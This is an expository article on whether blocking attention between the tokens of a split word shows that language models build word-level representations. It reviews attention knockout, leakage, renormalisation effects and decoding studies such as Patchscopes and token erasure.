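# Does blocking attention between the pieces of a word show that a language model builds word-level representations?

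## Word pieces, attention and the claim under test

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and many are smaller than a word. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer word is split into several. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness".

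Neither "h" nor "appiness" means anything in English, yet language models handle words split this way well. A natural guess is that the network combines the three pieces into a single representation of the word. One way to look for this representation is to block the routes by which the pieces exchange information and measure what stops working. Researchers call the general technique attention knockout. A within-word knockout blocks only the routes among the tokens of one word.

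### How a word comes to be in pieces

Busigin and Pinter (2026) note in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that nearly all current language models use sub-word tokenization. A sub-word token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The most widely used method for choosing the tokens is byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*. It starts from the single bytes of a large body of text, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats. To encode a new text, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The same text therefore always yields the same tokens, called its canonical tokens. Because the merges depend on frequency rather than grammar, a fragment like "appiness" can become a token.

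The vocabulary also contains many short tokens, so a researcher can bypass the tokenizer and give the model a different split of the same string. For example, Kaplan and colleagues feed "cats" as "ca" and "ts". The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. The eleven letters of "unhappiness" can be split in 1,024 ways if the vocabulary contains every fragment (author's calculation). The finest split is character-level input, where each letter is its own token.

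Almost none of these odd splits appear in training, but many models handle them anyway. Zheng and colleagues ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept on average 93.4% of its normal performance when the text was split randomly and 90.8% when it was split into characters. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The models may rebuild the units they know or work from the letters, and the benchmark scores fit either account. The scores also depend on things that have little to do with joining pieces. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning often interpreted a prompt given in characters correctly but still produced garbled text, apparently because they continued what looked like misspelled writing.

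Detokenization is the supposed process by which a model combines the tokens of a word into one representation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to work from 2022, which found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

### How information moves between positions

The models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for every token in the text and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B, a model that recurs in this research, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the view of this vector as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the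 original token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

Each layer writes twice. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The second step, the MLP sublayer (multi-layer perceptron, or feedforward network), applies the same transformation to each position separately. The MLP at "appiness" uses the vector at that position, not the one at "un".

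Attention is different. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector there, and then mixes values from different positions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, write the operation for one head like this:

$$a_{ti} = \operatorname{softmax}_{i \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

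The weight $a_{ti}$ measures how much position $t$ reads from position $i$. It is large when the query at $t$ matches the key at $i$, and the softmax makes the weights at each position add up to one. The condition $i \le t$ makes the attention causal, so a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Normalization, which the equations above leave out, also acts on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information between positions. Xu and colleagues make an exception for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also move information along the sequence.

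In "unhappiness", then, the position of "un" receives no information from the other two pieces. The position of "h" can receive information from "un", and the position of "appiness" can receive it from both. Within the word, the model can therefore combine all three pieces only at the last one. An attention edge is a route by which one position receives information from another in a given layer. Excluding the edge from each position to itself, the word has three edges in every layer, and the same word fed in as eleven characters has 55 (author's calculation).

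Xu and colleagues prove that, to first order, a change at one position affects a later one only if a chain of attention leads from the first to the second. The pieces of a word sit next to each other and information only travels forward, so every chain from "un" to "appiness" stays within the word. Cutting the three edges in every layer would therefore completely stop information from "un" reaching "appiness" (author's inference). That position would have only its own letters and whatever earlier text suggests about the word.

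That isolation is limited. Many experiments cut attention in only some layers, so the pieces can still exchange information in the others. Even if attention between the pieces is cut in every layer, the next word in the sentence can still attend to "un", "h" and "appiness" separately, and the model can combine them there. Leakage is information that reaches its destination through other layers or positions despite a knockout. Because of possible leakage, a within-word knockout can stop the model from representing the whole word at its last piece without stopping it from doing so elsewhere.

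### What "builds word-level representations" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims of increasing strength, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The weakest claim is that the pieces exchange information. Attention does this between almost any neighbouring tokens. Busigin and Pinter compared split words with ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and found that early attention carried information forward in both, but the effect was roughly eight times as large in split words. According to their analysis, attention passes along a small signal specific to the earlier token rather than the finished word, and the MLP at the last position assembles the word from that signal and the local piece. An experiment that detects exchange therefore shows only that attention delivers parts of the word.

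A stronger claim is that the word's identity can be decoded from a single state. The restriction to one state matters because the letters of "unhappiness" fix the word before the network has done anything, so a decoder with access to all positions would succeed trivially. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a good parallel from vision, where the signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. The interesting finding would be one vector, at one position, from which a simple readout gives the word.

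The strongest claim is that later computation uses that state as a unit. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from decodability, since a state can hold relevant information in an accessible format without later computation using it. This happens in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and in which the ease of extracting a property from the hidden states was a poor guide to its importance for behaviour. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defends the strongest claim but concedes that a decodable word might be a by-product of the computation.

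The phrase "as a unit" also matters to the claim. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that a system be able to exploit the content of a state, and illustrates this with a map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk is not using it as a map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose the last piece of "unhappiness" came to carry the word "happiness" by mistake, and the rest of the model then continued as if the text had read "happiness" (author's example). That error would be much better evidence for a word unit than a drop in accuracy, because it would depend on the content of the state.

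For the purposes of the knockout experiments, a state counts as a word-level representation only if both of the stronger claims hold: it carries the identity of the whole word, and later computation uses it as a unit.

### The argument, and what it leaves open

Yang and colleagues gave models character-level input and masked the attention among characters that belong to the same canonical token. Their reasoning has a simple form. If attention between the pieces builds the word, then cutting that attention should harm whatever depends on the word. Cutting it does harm those things: fewer canonical tokens were decodable from the hidden states, and accuracy on question-answering tasks fell. Therefore attention between the pieces builds the word. (They have other evidence as well, and their case does not rest on the mask alone.)

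The conclusion does not follow from the premises. A blown fuse will put out a lamp, but a lamp can also be out because its bulb has failed. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, and it is especially likely when interpreting interventions on neural systems, because many different faults produce the same symptom. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, since we can learn from an intervention that a component matters without learning what it does. They give an example from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the immediate breakdown was not good evidence of what the region itself contributed.

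None of this makes the masking result worthless. A result is evidence for a hypothesis to the degree that the hypothesis predicts it more strongly than the rivals do. In the standard odds form of Bayes' rule (the application to knockouts is the author's own):

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{attention built the word})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{rival})}$$

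Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fall in accuracy has probability 0.95 if the model builds words, and 0.90 under a rival hypothesis that almost any early cut does damage. Observing the fall multiplies the odds in favor of word-building by only about 1.06. Now suppose the within-word cut does serious harm and a cut of the same size elsewhere does little. If that pattern has probability 0.7 under word-building and 0.1 under the rival, the odds go up sevenfold. The same mask can therefore yield weak or strong evidence, depending on what else the experimenters measured.

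Blocking attention between a word's pieces could harm the model for reasons other than the loss of a word-level representation. One is general disruption, which is damage that any intervention of similar size would cause, regardless of what the blocked edges do. Attention may also assemble chunks smaller than a word, which the mask would break. Or it may pass along spelling and letter order, which later positions use directly, with no state anywhere that stands for the word.

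General disruption sometimes has a large effect. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two, asked Llama 2-7B for the capital, and removed the MLP updates at the last piece that promoted the country's name. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41%. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen updates lowered it to 74%. By a rough estimate, general disruption accounts for 14 of the 47 points lost (author's calculation), and without the random comparison those points would have been attributed to losing the word.

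A canonical token can, by definition, be smaller than a word, so the model may be assembling chunks smaller than words. Suppose a tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and the model receives the word as characters. A mask among the characters of each canonical token blocks the one edge inside "un" and the 28 edges inside "appiness", while "h" has no edges to block. The other 26 of the word's 55 edges, which connect the three chunks, stay open (author's calculation). For this word, harm from the mask would be evidence that the model assembles "un" and "appiness", but only indirect evidence that it assembles the whole word. The pieces exchange information under both the chunk account and the spelling account, so further proof of exchange would not rule out either one.

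The opposite error is to conclude from a weak effect that attention between the pieces does not build the word. The argument is logically valid, but it assumes that cutting this attention would do harm if it did build the word. That holds only if the cut closed every route and nothing made up for it. Xu and colleagues, who study which parts of a prompt an output depends on, prove that removing an input can have no effect even when that input decides the output. This can happen when content is duplicated, because the remaining copy fills in for the one removed. On such prompts the removal test scored between 54.0 and 68.8, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect discrimination. A split word is in much the same position when earlier text already contains it or strongly implies it.

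Models can also compensate for blocked attention. Hu and colleagues point to self-repair, in which later components partly make up for the loss of an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. A mask that begins at a late layer may also have little effect because earlier layers have already finished building the word's representation.

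## Attention knockout in factual recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout to study how language models recall facts, such as how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The sentence has a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model predicts the answer at the last position. The vector at that position starts out with information only about "by", so any information about Beats Music must reach it through attention. If researchers block that attention in certain layers and the probability of "Apple" falls, attention in those layers was carrying information the prediction needed. The name comes from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to learn what it does.

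An older technique, causal tracing, corrupts the subject and then restores single hidden states to see which ones bring the answer back. Researchers use it to locate information in the model, and they use knockout to find where that information moves.

### How the mask works

Every attention head in these models already has a mask. Before the softmax, the head adds a number $M_{ti}$ to the score between the reading position $t$ and the position $i$ that it reads from:

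$$a_{ti} = \operatorname{softmax}_{i}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ti}\right)$$

Normally $M_{ti}$ is zero for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones. The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero, which prevents a position from attending to later ones. A knockout sets one more entry $M_{ti}$ to $-\infty$ in every head of the chosen layer. It does not change the model's parameters.

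Attention knockout removes one input and increases the weights on the others, because the softmax makes the remaining weights add up to one. In an invented example, the last piece of a word puts a weight of 0.5 on the previous piece, 0.3 on itself and 0.2 on the start token, a marker that many tokenizers put in front of a text. Blocking attention to the previous piece changes these weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

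How much this matters depends on the weight that the blocked edge used to have. Call that weight $a_b$, the value at the blocked position $v_b$, and the head's mix of values $m$ before the cut and $m'$ after it. Since $m = a_b v_b + (1 - a_b)\,m'$, the cut changes the mix by

$$m' - m = a_b\,(m' - v_b)$$

and multiplies every surviving weight by $1/(1-a_b)$ (author's derivation). At $a_b = 0.5$ the surviving weights double. At 0.98 they grow fiftyfold, and a head that had hardly looked at the start token may now read little else. Harm after a knockout could come from the missing input or from the inflated ones.

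Descriptions of the method tend to leave out that blocking some attention connections changes the weights on the rest. For example, *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how irrelevant images distract models that read both pictures and text, applies the same mask in a band of middle layers. It notes that all other attention connections stay unchanged, which is true of the connections themselves but not of their weights.

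An alternative is to set the weight to zero after the softmax. In the example, the weights would then be 0, 0.3 and 0.2. The remaining weights don't grow, but the total is only 0.5, which the head never produces in normal use. Geva and colleagues mention a method from the same year that zeroes the value vectors instead, and say that it has the same blocking effect as theirs. It blocks the same route, but is arithmetically the same as zeroing the weights after the softmax. Since blocking before and after the softmax distorts the remaining inputs in different ways, running both would be an easy check that the missing input is responsible for the harm (author's proposal).

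To block attention between two positions, a knockout must set the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax or the weight to zero after it. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) describes setting attention scores to zero, which blocks attention only if "score" means the value after the softmax. A zero before the softmax would leave the position some weight, because $e^0 = 1$.

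### What the first knockouts found

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion. They sampled queries that each model already answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They then blocked attention from the last position to either the subject positions, the non-subject positions or itself, in a window of 9 consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J. They slid the window through the network and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer.

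Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the non-subject positions lowered it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position receives information about the relation some layers before it receives information about the subject. This order held whether the subject came before or after the relation in the sentence.

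These are relative falls. If an answer's probability falls by 60% from 0.9, it is still 0.36 (author's calculation), and the answer may well remain the model's first choice. So we can't tell from these figures how many facts the model would get wrong.

Some of the fall also has nothing to do with the subject. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position in the text usually did substantial damage, regardless of which token stood there. When they repeated the experiment with the first position left readable, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, blocking the non-subject positions in layers 5 to 20 had lowered the probability by about 20%, but with the first position readable it did so by less than 5%. Roughly a third of the original drop for the subject may therefore come from blocking the first position (author's calculation). This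 comparison is imperfect because, when the subject opens the sentence, leaving the first position readable also leaves the subject's first token readable. The timing of the peaks, which the experiment was designed to find, stayed the same, but the size of the drops depended on whether the first position was blocked.

The same problem could affect a within-word knockout. If the tested word comes first in the prompt, with no start token before it, the mask stops the word's later pieces from attending to the first position. Some of the harm would then occur even if the model never combined the pieces into a word (author's inference).

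### The last token of a name

The study's results for subjects with several tokens are the most relevant to word-level representations. For example, the name "Pietro Mennea" reaches the model as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only the last of these four positions can read all the others. Geva and colleagues therefore suspected that the model gathers information about a subject at the subject's last token. To test this in GPT-2 XL, they let the last position of the sentence read only one of the subject's tokens. When they blocked the subject's last token, the probability of the answer typically fell by 50–100%. When they left only that token readable, the prediction usually stayed the same.

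They then passed the vector at the subject's last token through the model's output layer, as if it were a final state, and listed the 50 most probable tokens. For "Iron Man" the list included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". To score the lists automatically, they used an "attributes rate", which measures how many of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after filtering out common words and fragments. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower for the input embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the best single token of a name averaged 19.3%, and the mean of all the name's embeddings averaged 4.1%. The network's layers must therefore have added most of the attributes to the vector.

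Geva and colleagues tested which sublayers supplied the attributes by deleting either the MLP updates or the attention updates at the subject's last token in ten consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL, then measuring the attributes rate at layer 40. Deleting the early MLP updates lowered the rate by about 88% on average, compared with less than 30% for the attention updates.

This fits Busigin and Pinter's account, in which attention delivers a small signal and the MLP does most of the combining. The pieces of a name may still need to be joined, though, because deleting attention in ten layers leaves 38 others in which it can carry information from "Piet" to "nea" (author's calculation). The attributes rate can also stay high without joining, because one piece of a name can suggest many of the name's attributes on its own.

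The study contains evidence that a single token of the subject is sometimes enough to produce the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the model's answer as its top token. Geva and colleagues call this an extraction event. For 30.2% of these events, they found a head whose parameters alone linked a single subject token with the answer. One such head links "van", from "Philippus van Limborch", with "Amsterdam". A model could therefore answer "Amsterdam" without representing the whole name. Blocking attention to the subject would still ruin the answer, and the result would look the same as if the model had used a representation of the whole name (author's inference).

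The work on factual recall supports part of the claim about word-level representations. Later layers depend on one state at the end of a multi-token name, and that state holds a lot of information about what the name refers to. The experiments don't establish that this state identifies the whole name. Most of the names also consist of several words, which a model might combine differently from the pieces of one word.

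### Leakage

Information can get past a knockout in two ways. Suppose we block attention from the last position of "Beats Music is owned by" to the subject in layers 20 to 28. The last position may already have received information from the subject in layer 12, and its residual stream would still carry it. Or "owned" may have received that information in layer 12, and the last position can then get it from "owned" in layer 22.

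Geva and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and say it is why they block a range of layers instead of one. They also point out that if blocking an edge harms the prediction despite the leakage, the edge is still critical. That argument holds for positive results, but a small effect could still mean that information leaked around the block. Blocking more layers also doesn't close the second route, because the last position can still read "owned" in every layer.

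In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) showed that the second route exists, using prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In Pythia-6.9B they found an attention head that read only from the relation tokens but still extracted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. They guessed that an earlier head had copied facts about the player onto the word "sport". To check, they blocked the relation tokens from reading the subject. The head then produced much the same set of sports whoever the player was, and no longer favoured the correct one.

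They ran a similar test on heads that read from both the subject and the relation, for 18 combinations of head and prompt. They measured the correct answer's rank among all the tokens that a head promoted from the relation positions, where a larger number means a less prominent answer. After the knockout, the average rank went from 1,278 to 1,446. That average is a poor guide because almost all of the change comes from one combination, which started at 22,594 and worsened by 2,860 places. Without it, the average change is nine places. The rank worsened in 11 of the 18 cases, improved in 3 and stayed the same in 4 (author's calculations). I think the single head in Pythia-6.9B is better evidence, because there the knockout removed a specific behaviour that the copying hypothesis predicts.

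If GPT-2 XL and GPT-J copy facts in the same way, the 60% fall in the original experiment understates how much the answer depends on the subject, because some subject information still arrives through the relation tokens. The 35–45% fall for non-subject positions may partly reflect the loss of subject information that had already moved there (author's inference).

### Which layers to block

Researchers choose the layers for a knockout in four main ways, and the same result means something different under each. The table gives the author's summary, assuming that no other position relays the information.

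| Layers blocked | If performance falls | If performance holds |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | That layer supplies something that no other layer replaces | Other layers can supply it, or nothing useful moves there |
| A window of layers | Something useful moves within the window | The layers before or after the window are enough |
| First layer up to layer *k* | Reading after layer *k* comes too late or delivers too little | Reading after layer *k* is enough |
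| Layer *k* up to the last | Reading before layer *k* is not enough | The earlier layers have already delivered what the model needs |

Blocking attention in one layer locates an effect most precisely, but it can easily miss a process spread across several layers. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the relation in a single layer made no significant difference, even though wider windows showed that the prediction depended on it. The drops grew as the windows widened, so comparing a drop from a 9-layer window with one from a 21-layer window tells us little.

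Blocking attention through the last layer prevents the information from arriving in a later layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) does this on a small scale, blocking attention from the last position to certain tokens in the final two layers to reduce leakage. Information that reached the last position in earlier layers is still available there.

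Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) combine the schedules in *Progressive Cramming*. They trained a single input vector from which a frozen model could reproduce a whole passage, and found that placing this vector before a text made the model worse at other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, fell from 61.9% to 40.8% with the vector in front, where guessing gives 25%. They then blocked attention to the vector, and the score rose when this reduced the vector's effect.

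Blocking attention from the first layer upwards restored normal accuracy after only the first several of the 32 layers. Blocking from the last layer downwards barely improved accuracy until the mask reached the early layers. Both results are needed to show that the harm starts early in the network. The first doesn't rule out that blocking only late layers would also have worked, and the second doesn't show how many early layers matter.

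Attention weights alone would have suggested the wrong layers. The vector attracted 20–60% of all attention in some layers, but when Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to it one layer at a time, blocking the late layers where it attracted the most made little difference. Removing 60% of a head's attention multiplies the remaining weights by 2.5 after renormalization (author's calculation), so the small effect means that inflation on that scale can be fairly harmless, at least in a single late layer.

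For a split word, blocking attention between the pieces from layer *k* to the last would show by which layer the final piece has received the information it needs. Blocking from the first layer to *k* would show whether the model can still join the pieces after layer *k*. Even if it can, it may normally join them much earlier and use later layers only because the earlier attention was blocked (author's inference). Self-repair, where other parts of the network compensate for the blocked attention, would make both results harder to interpret.

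### The method in other languages and models

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, used the knockout to test whether Llama-3.2-3B recalls facts in the same way in six languages. Their one change to the method was to mark the informative relation words by hand, such as "religion" in a question about a country's main religion, whereas Geva and colleagues had counted every non-subject token as part of the relation. With a window of six layers, blocking either the subject or the relation caused large drops in layers 10 to 20, and the pattern was very similar for English and non-English prompts.

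Despite this similarity, less of the right information reached the last position in non-English prompts. When Lu and colleagues decoded that position at layer 16, the relation word, in English, was the top token for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of the others. The knockout had identified the layers in which information moves, but detecting this difference required decoding the hidden state.

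When subject information reaches the last position seems to generalise across models better than when relation information does. Fierro and colleagues tested three multilingual models and found that subject information reached the last position in the later layers, as in GPT-2 XL. Information from the other tokens arrived throughout the network, with two peaks in two of the models, and they concluded that the knockout alone could not determine the path that relation information takes. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports a notable drop from blocking the subject in late-intermediate layers of Mamba models, which use state-space layers instead of ordinary attention.

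## Reading whole words from their last token

In factual recall, information about a name collects at the name's last token. Kaplan and colleagues asked whether information about a single word also collects at its last token, and whether the hidden state there identifies the word. Most of their evidence comes from reading hidden states. They deleted some MLP updates but never blocked attention, so their experiments show more about what the last token holds than about how the information got there.

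### Telling words from nonwords

The simplest experiment tested whether Llama 2-7B represents real words differently from made-up ones. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping each token in its usual position so that "ing" still came at the end. They then classified each string as a word or nonword by comparing the hidden state at its last token with those in a training set and using the labels of the four most similar. In the earliest layers, accuracy was little better than the 50% expected from guessing. It rose quickly between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

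The pieces of a real word often appear together, while shuffled pieces rarely do, so the classifier might only have detected familiar combinations. A repeat of the test checked this by using the state at the penultimate token of words with at least three tokens. In "unhappiness", that token is "h", whose state can include information from "un" but not from "appiness". "Un" and "h" appear together at least as often as the whole word does, so a classifier that relied on familiar combinations should have worked here too, but this one reached only 61%.

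The gap isn't explained by the last token of a three-token word being able to attend to one more piece than the penultimate token. The last token of a two-token word can attend to exactly as many pieces as the penultimate token of a three-token word, and 53% of the words had only two tokens. To reach 89% overall, the classifier must have classified at least about 79% of the two-token strings correctly, even if it scored perfectly on the longer ones (author's calculation, assuming that the nonwords had the same mix of lengths). Frequency may explain some of the gap, since shorter words tend to be more common and the words that the classifier missed were often rare, such as "Unitarianism".

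This experiment supports the weakest of the three claims, that the pieces exchange information. The state at the last token must reflect the earlier pieces, because it separates words from nonwords with the same ending. But being a word is a yes-or-no property, so a general familiarity signal could produce the same score without identifying the word.

A probe trained to name the word can succeed by memorising. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to give the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", using the state at the last piece when a word had several. In English, linear probes scored 80–100% in the early layers and less in deeper ones. Probes trained on random labels, one for each word form, did about as well. The high scores may therefore show only that different words have different states, which a probe can learn to match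 with any label.

### Decoding the word itself

Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by decoding words without a trained probe. For words that are normally single tokens, they used the model's own input embeddings. For example, Llama 2-7B has an input embedding for "cats", the vector that enters the first layer when the tokenizer produces that token. They split the word into "ca" and "ts" and checked at each layer which input embedding was closest to the hidden state at "ts". If it was the embedding of "cats", they counted the word as recovered. This is a variant of the logit lens, which compares hidden states with the output embeddings to read off the model's next-token prediction.

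They took words from Wikipedia text, split each one at random into two to five pieces, and kept the 100 preceding tokens as context. The recovery rate was high from layer 8 and peaked at over 80% in layer 15. Across all layers, they recovered 93.2% of the words at least once. Chance matches can't account for this, because the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. When they used typos to break up the words instead, as in "develoment", the rate peaked at about 40%, and they recovered 66% of the words in at least one layer.

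The rates were only slightly lower without any context, so the pieces were enough for most words. With context, the state at "ts" could resemble "cats" because the model copied the word from a few lines earlier.

A word that normally takes several tokens has no embedding of its own to compare with. For these words, the researchers used a method from *Patchscopes* (2024), which takes a hidden state from one prompt, inserts it into another, and lets the model continue. The second prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the state from the word's last token in place of X. They counted an attempt as a success if the model generated all the tokens of the original word. Since nothing else in the prompt indicates the word, the information must come from the inserted vector.

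With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2-7B repeated 64% of the words correctly. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner lexicon may lack these words. But the method might fail even when the state identifies the word, because a vector from layer 6 is unlike the embeddings that the model normally receives as input (author's inference). The 64% is therefore good evidence that the lexicon contains those words, but the 22.6% is weaker evidence that it lacks others.

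These results support the claim that a single state carries the word's identity, but they don't show when the state acquires it. Single-token words that had been split were easiest to decode around layer 15 and natural multi-token words around layers 5 to 7, but the two measurements used different words and different decoders. Matching an input embedding requires the state to point in a particular direction, while Patchscopes only requires that the model can produce the word from it. An experimenter who used the layer-15 peak to choose the layers for a within-word knockout might start the block long after the model had joined the pieces (author's inference).

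### A word or a list of its pieces

Even a perfect score with Patchscopes would not show that the model represents a word as a unit. The last token's hidden state could instead hold the list "un", "h", "appiness", which would also let the model repeat "unhappiness".

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the same decoding to parts of words, and their results make this rival explanation more plausible. Their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the name "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la". They could decode "Lay" from the state at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the state at "la" in the fifth. They saw this gradual build-up in several languages and call it subword detokenization. They believe the model is assembling parts on the way to a word, but the decoding could also succeed if the model simply keeps a running record of the letters so far.

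Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, provide evidence against the idea that the last token of a word stores a list of the word's pieces. They trained linear probes on Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to recover nearby tokens from a hidden state, including the token at that position and the three before it. At the last tokens of multi-token words and names, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the current one. If the last token stored a list, the probes should have kept finding the earlier pieces. Other tokens did not show this drop. When a name was a single token, the probes could still recover the token before it almost every time.

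Feucht and colleagues argue that the probes' poor performance on these tokens can't be explained by such names being rare in the training data. Performance dropped much less on the first and middle tokens of the same names, and the names appeared in the training data about as often as other sequences did.

In Llama 2-7B, the state at a word's last piece comes to identify the word in roughly the same early layers where the pieces become harder to read from that state. We would expect this if a word representation replaced the list of pieces. The evidence is still indirect, because the two studies used different sets of words and a linear probe can miss information that the state holds in a nonlinear form. A better test would apply both methods to the same words and check whether the pieces stay readable for words that Patchscopes never decodes (author's proposal).

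Feucht and colleagues also tried to use this erasure to list the units that a model recognises. Let $D_k(t)$ be the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token $k$ places earlier, so that $D_0(t)$ concerns the token at $t$ itself. A sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$ gets the score

$$\psi = \frac{D_0(q) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\bigl[\,w_1(t)\,D_1(t) + w_2(t)\,D_2(t)\,\bigr]}{2n+1}$$

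where $w_k(t)$ is $+1$ if the token $k$ places before $t$ belongs to the sequence and $-1$ if it lies outside it. A sequence scores highly if its states lose information about its own tokens while keeping information about the text before it.

On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method extracted about 1,800 sequences from Llama 2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. High-scoring sequences included "Mediterranean" and "intermittently", but also "Sout" and "0 Women". The list contained only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles, perhaps partly because it left out sequences that occurred only once. For Llama 3-8B, 5% of the extracted sequences were words or names. Erasure therefore clearly occurs on average, but it is a poor guide to whether a model treats a particular word as a unit.

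### How the last piece gets its information

Only attention can bring "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness". To look for signs of this in Llama 2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much the second token of 5,571 two-token words attended to the first, and compared this with how much single-token words attended to the token before them. The split words attended more to the preceding token in layers 1 and 2, and less in layers 3 to 17. In the remaining 14 layers the direction of the difference varied, with significantly more attention in six of them. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model first gathers the pieces and then largely stops attending to them.

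*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* finds a similar tendency in the parameters of the smallest GPT-2 model, without running it on any text. In the first layer, the input at each position is the sum of a token embedding $e$ and a position embedding $p$, divided by a normalizing factor $\sigma$. The score that a head gives to position $i$ when reading from position $t$ is therefore

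$$s_{ti} = \frac{(e_t + p_t)\,W\,(e_i + p_i)^{\top}}{\sigma_t\,\sigma_i} + \frac{b\,(e_i + p_i)^{\top}}{\sigma_i}$$

where the head's parameters fix $W$ and $b$. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, $e_t W e_i^{\top} / (\sigma_t \sigma_i)$, measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another wherever the two stand. For the token "iens", head 7 gives the highest value to "sap", out of 50,257 tokens, and the next highest to "Al". These pairs make "sapiens" and "Aliens". The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens.

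Across the vocabulary, head 7's token term was good at identifying pairs common in web text, scoring 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the head also links "Jackson" with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it seems to link tokens that often occur together, whether or not they belong to one word. The study also does not explain how the model avoids joining tokens that are already complete words.

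Some heads look more specialised. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, compared 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word with sequences that did not. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 attended from the last token of the word most strongly to its first token, a pattern missing from the other sequences. They call this head a subjoiner head, a term from earlier work. Because it attends mainly from the last token to the first, a knockout that blocked only attention between neighbouring pieces would leave its main route open (author's inference).

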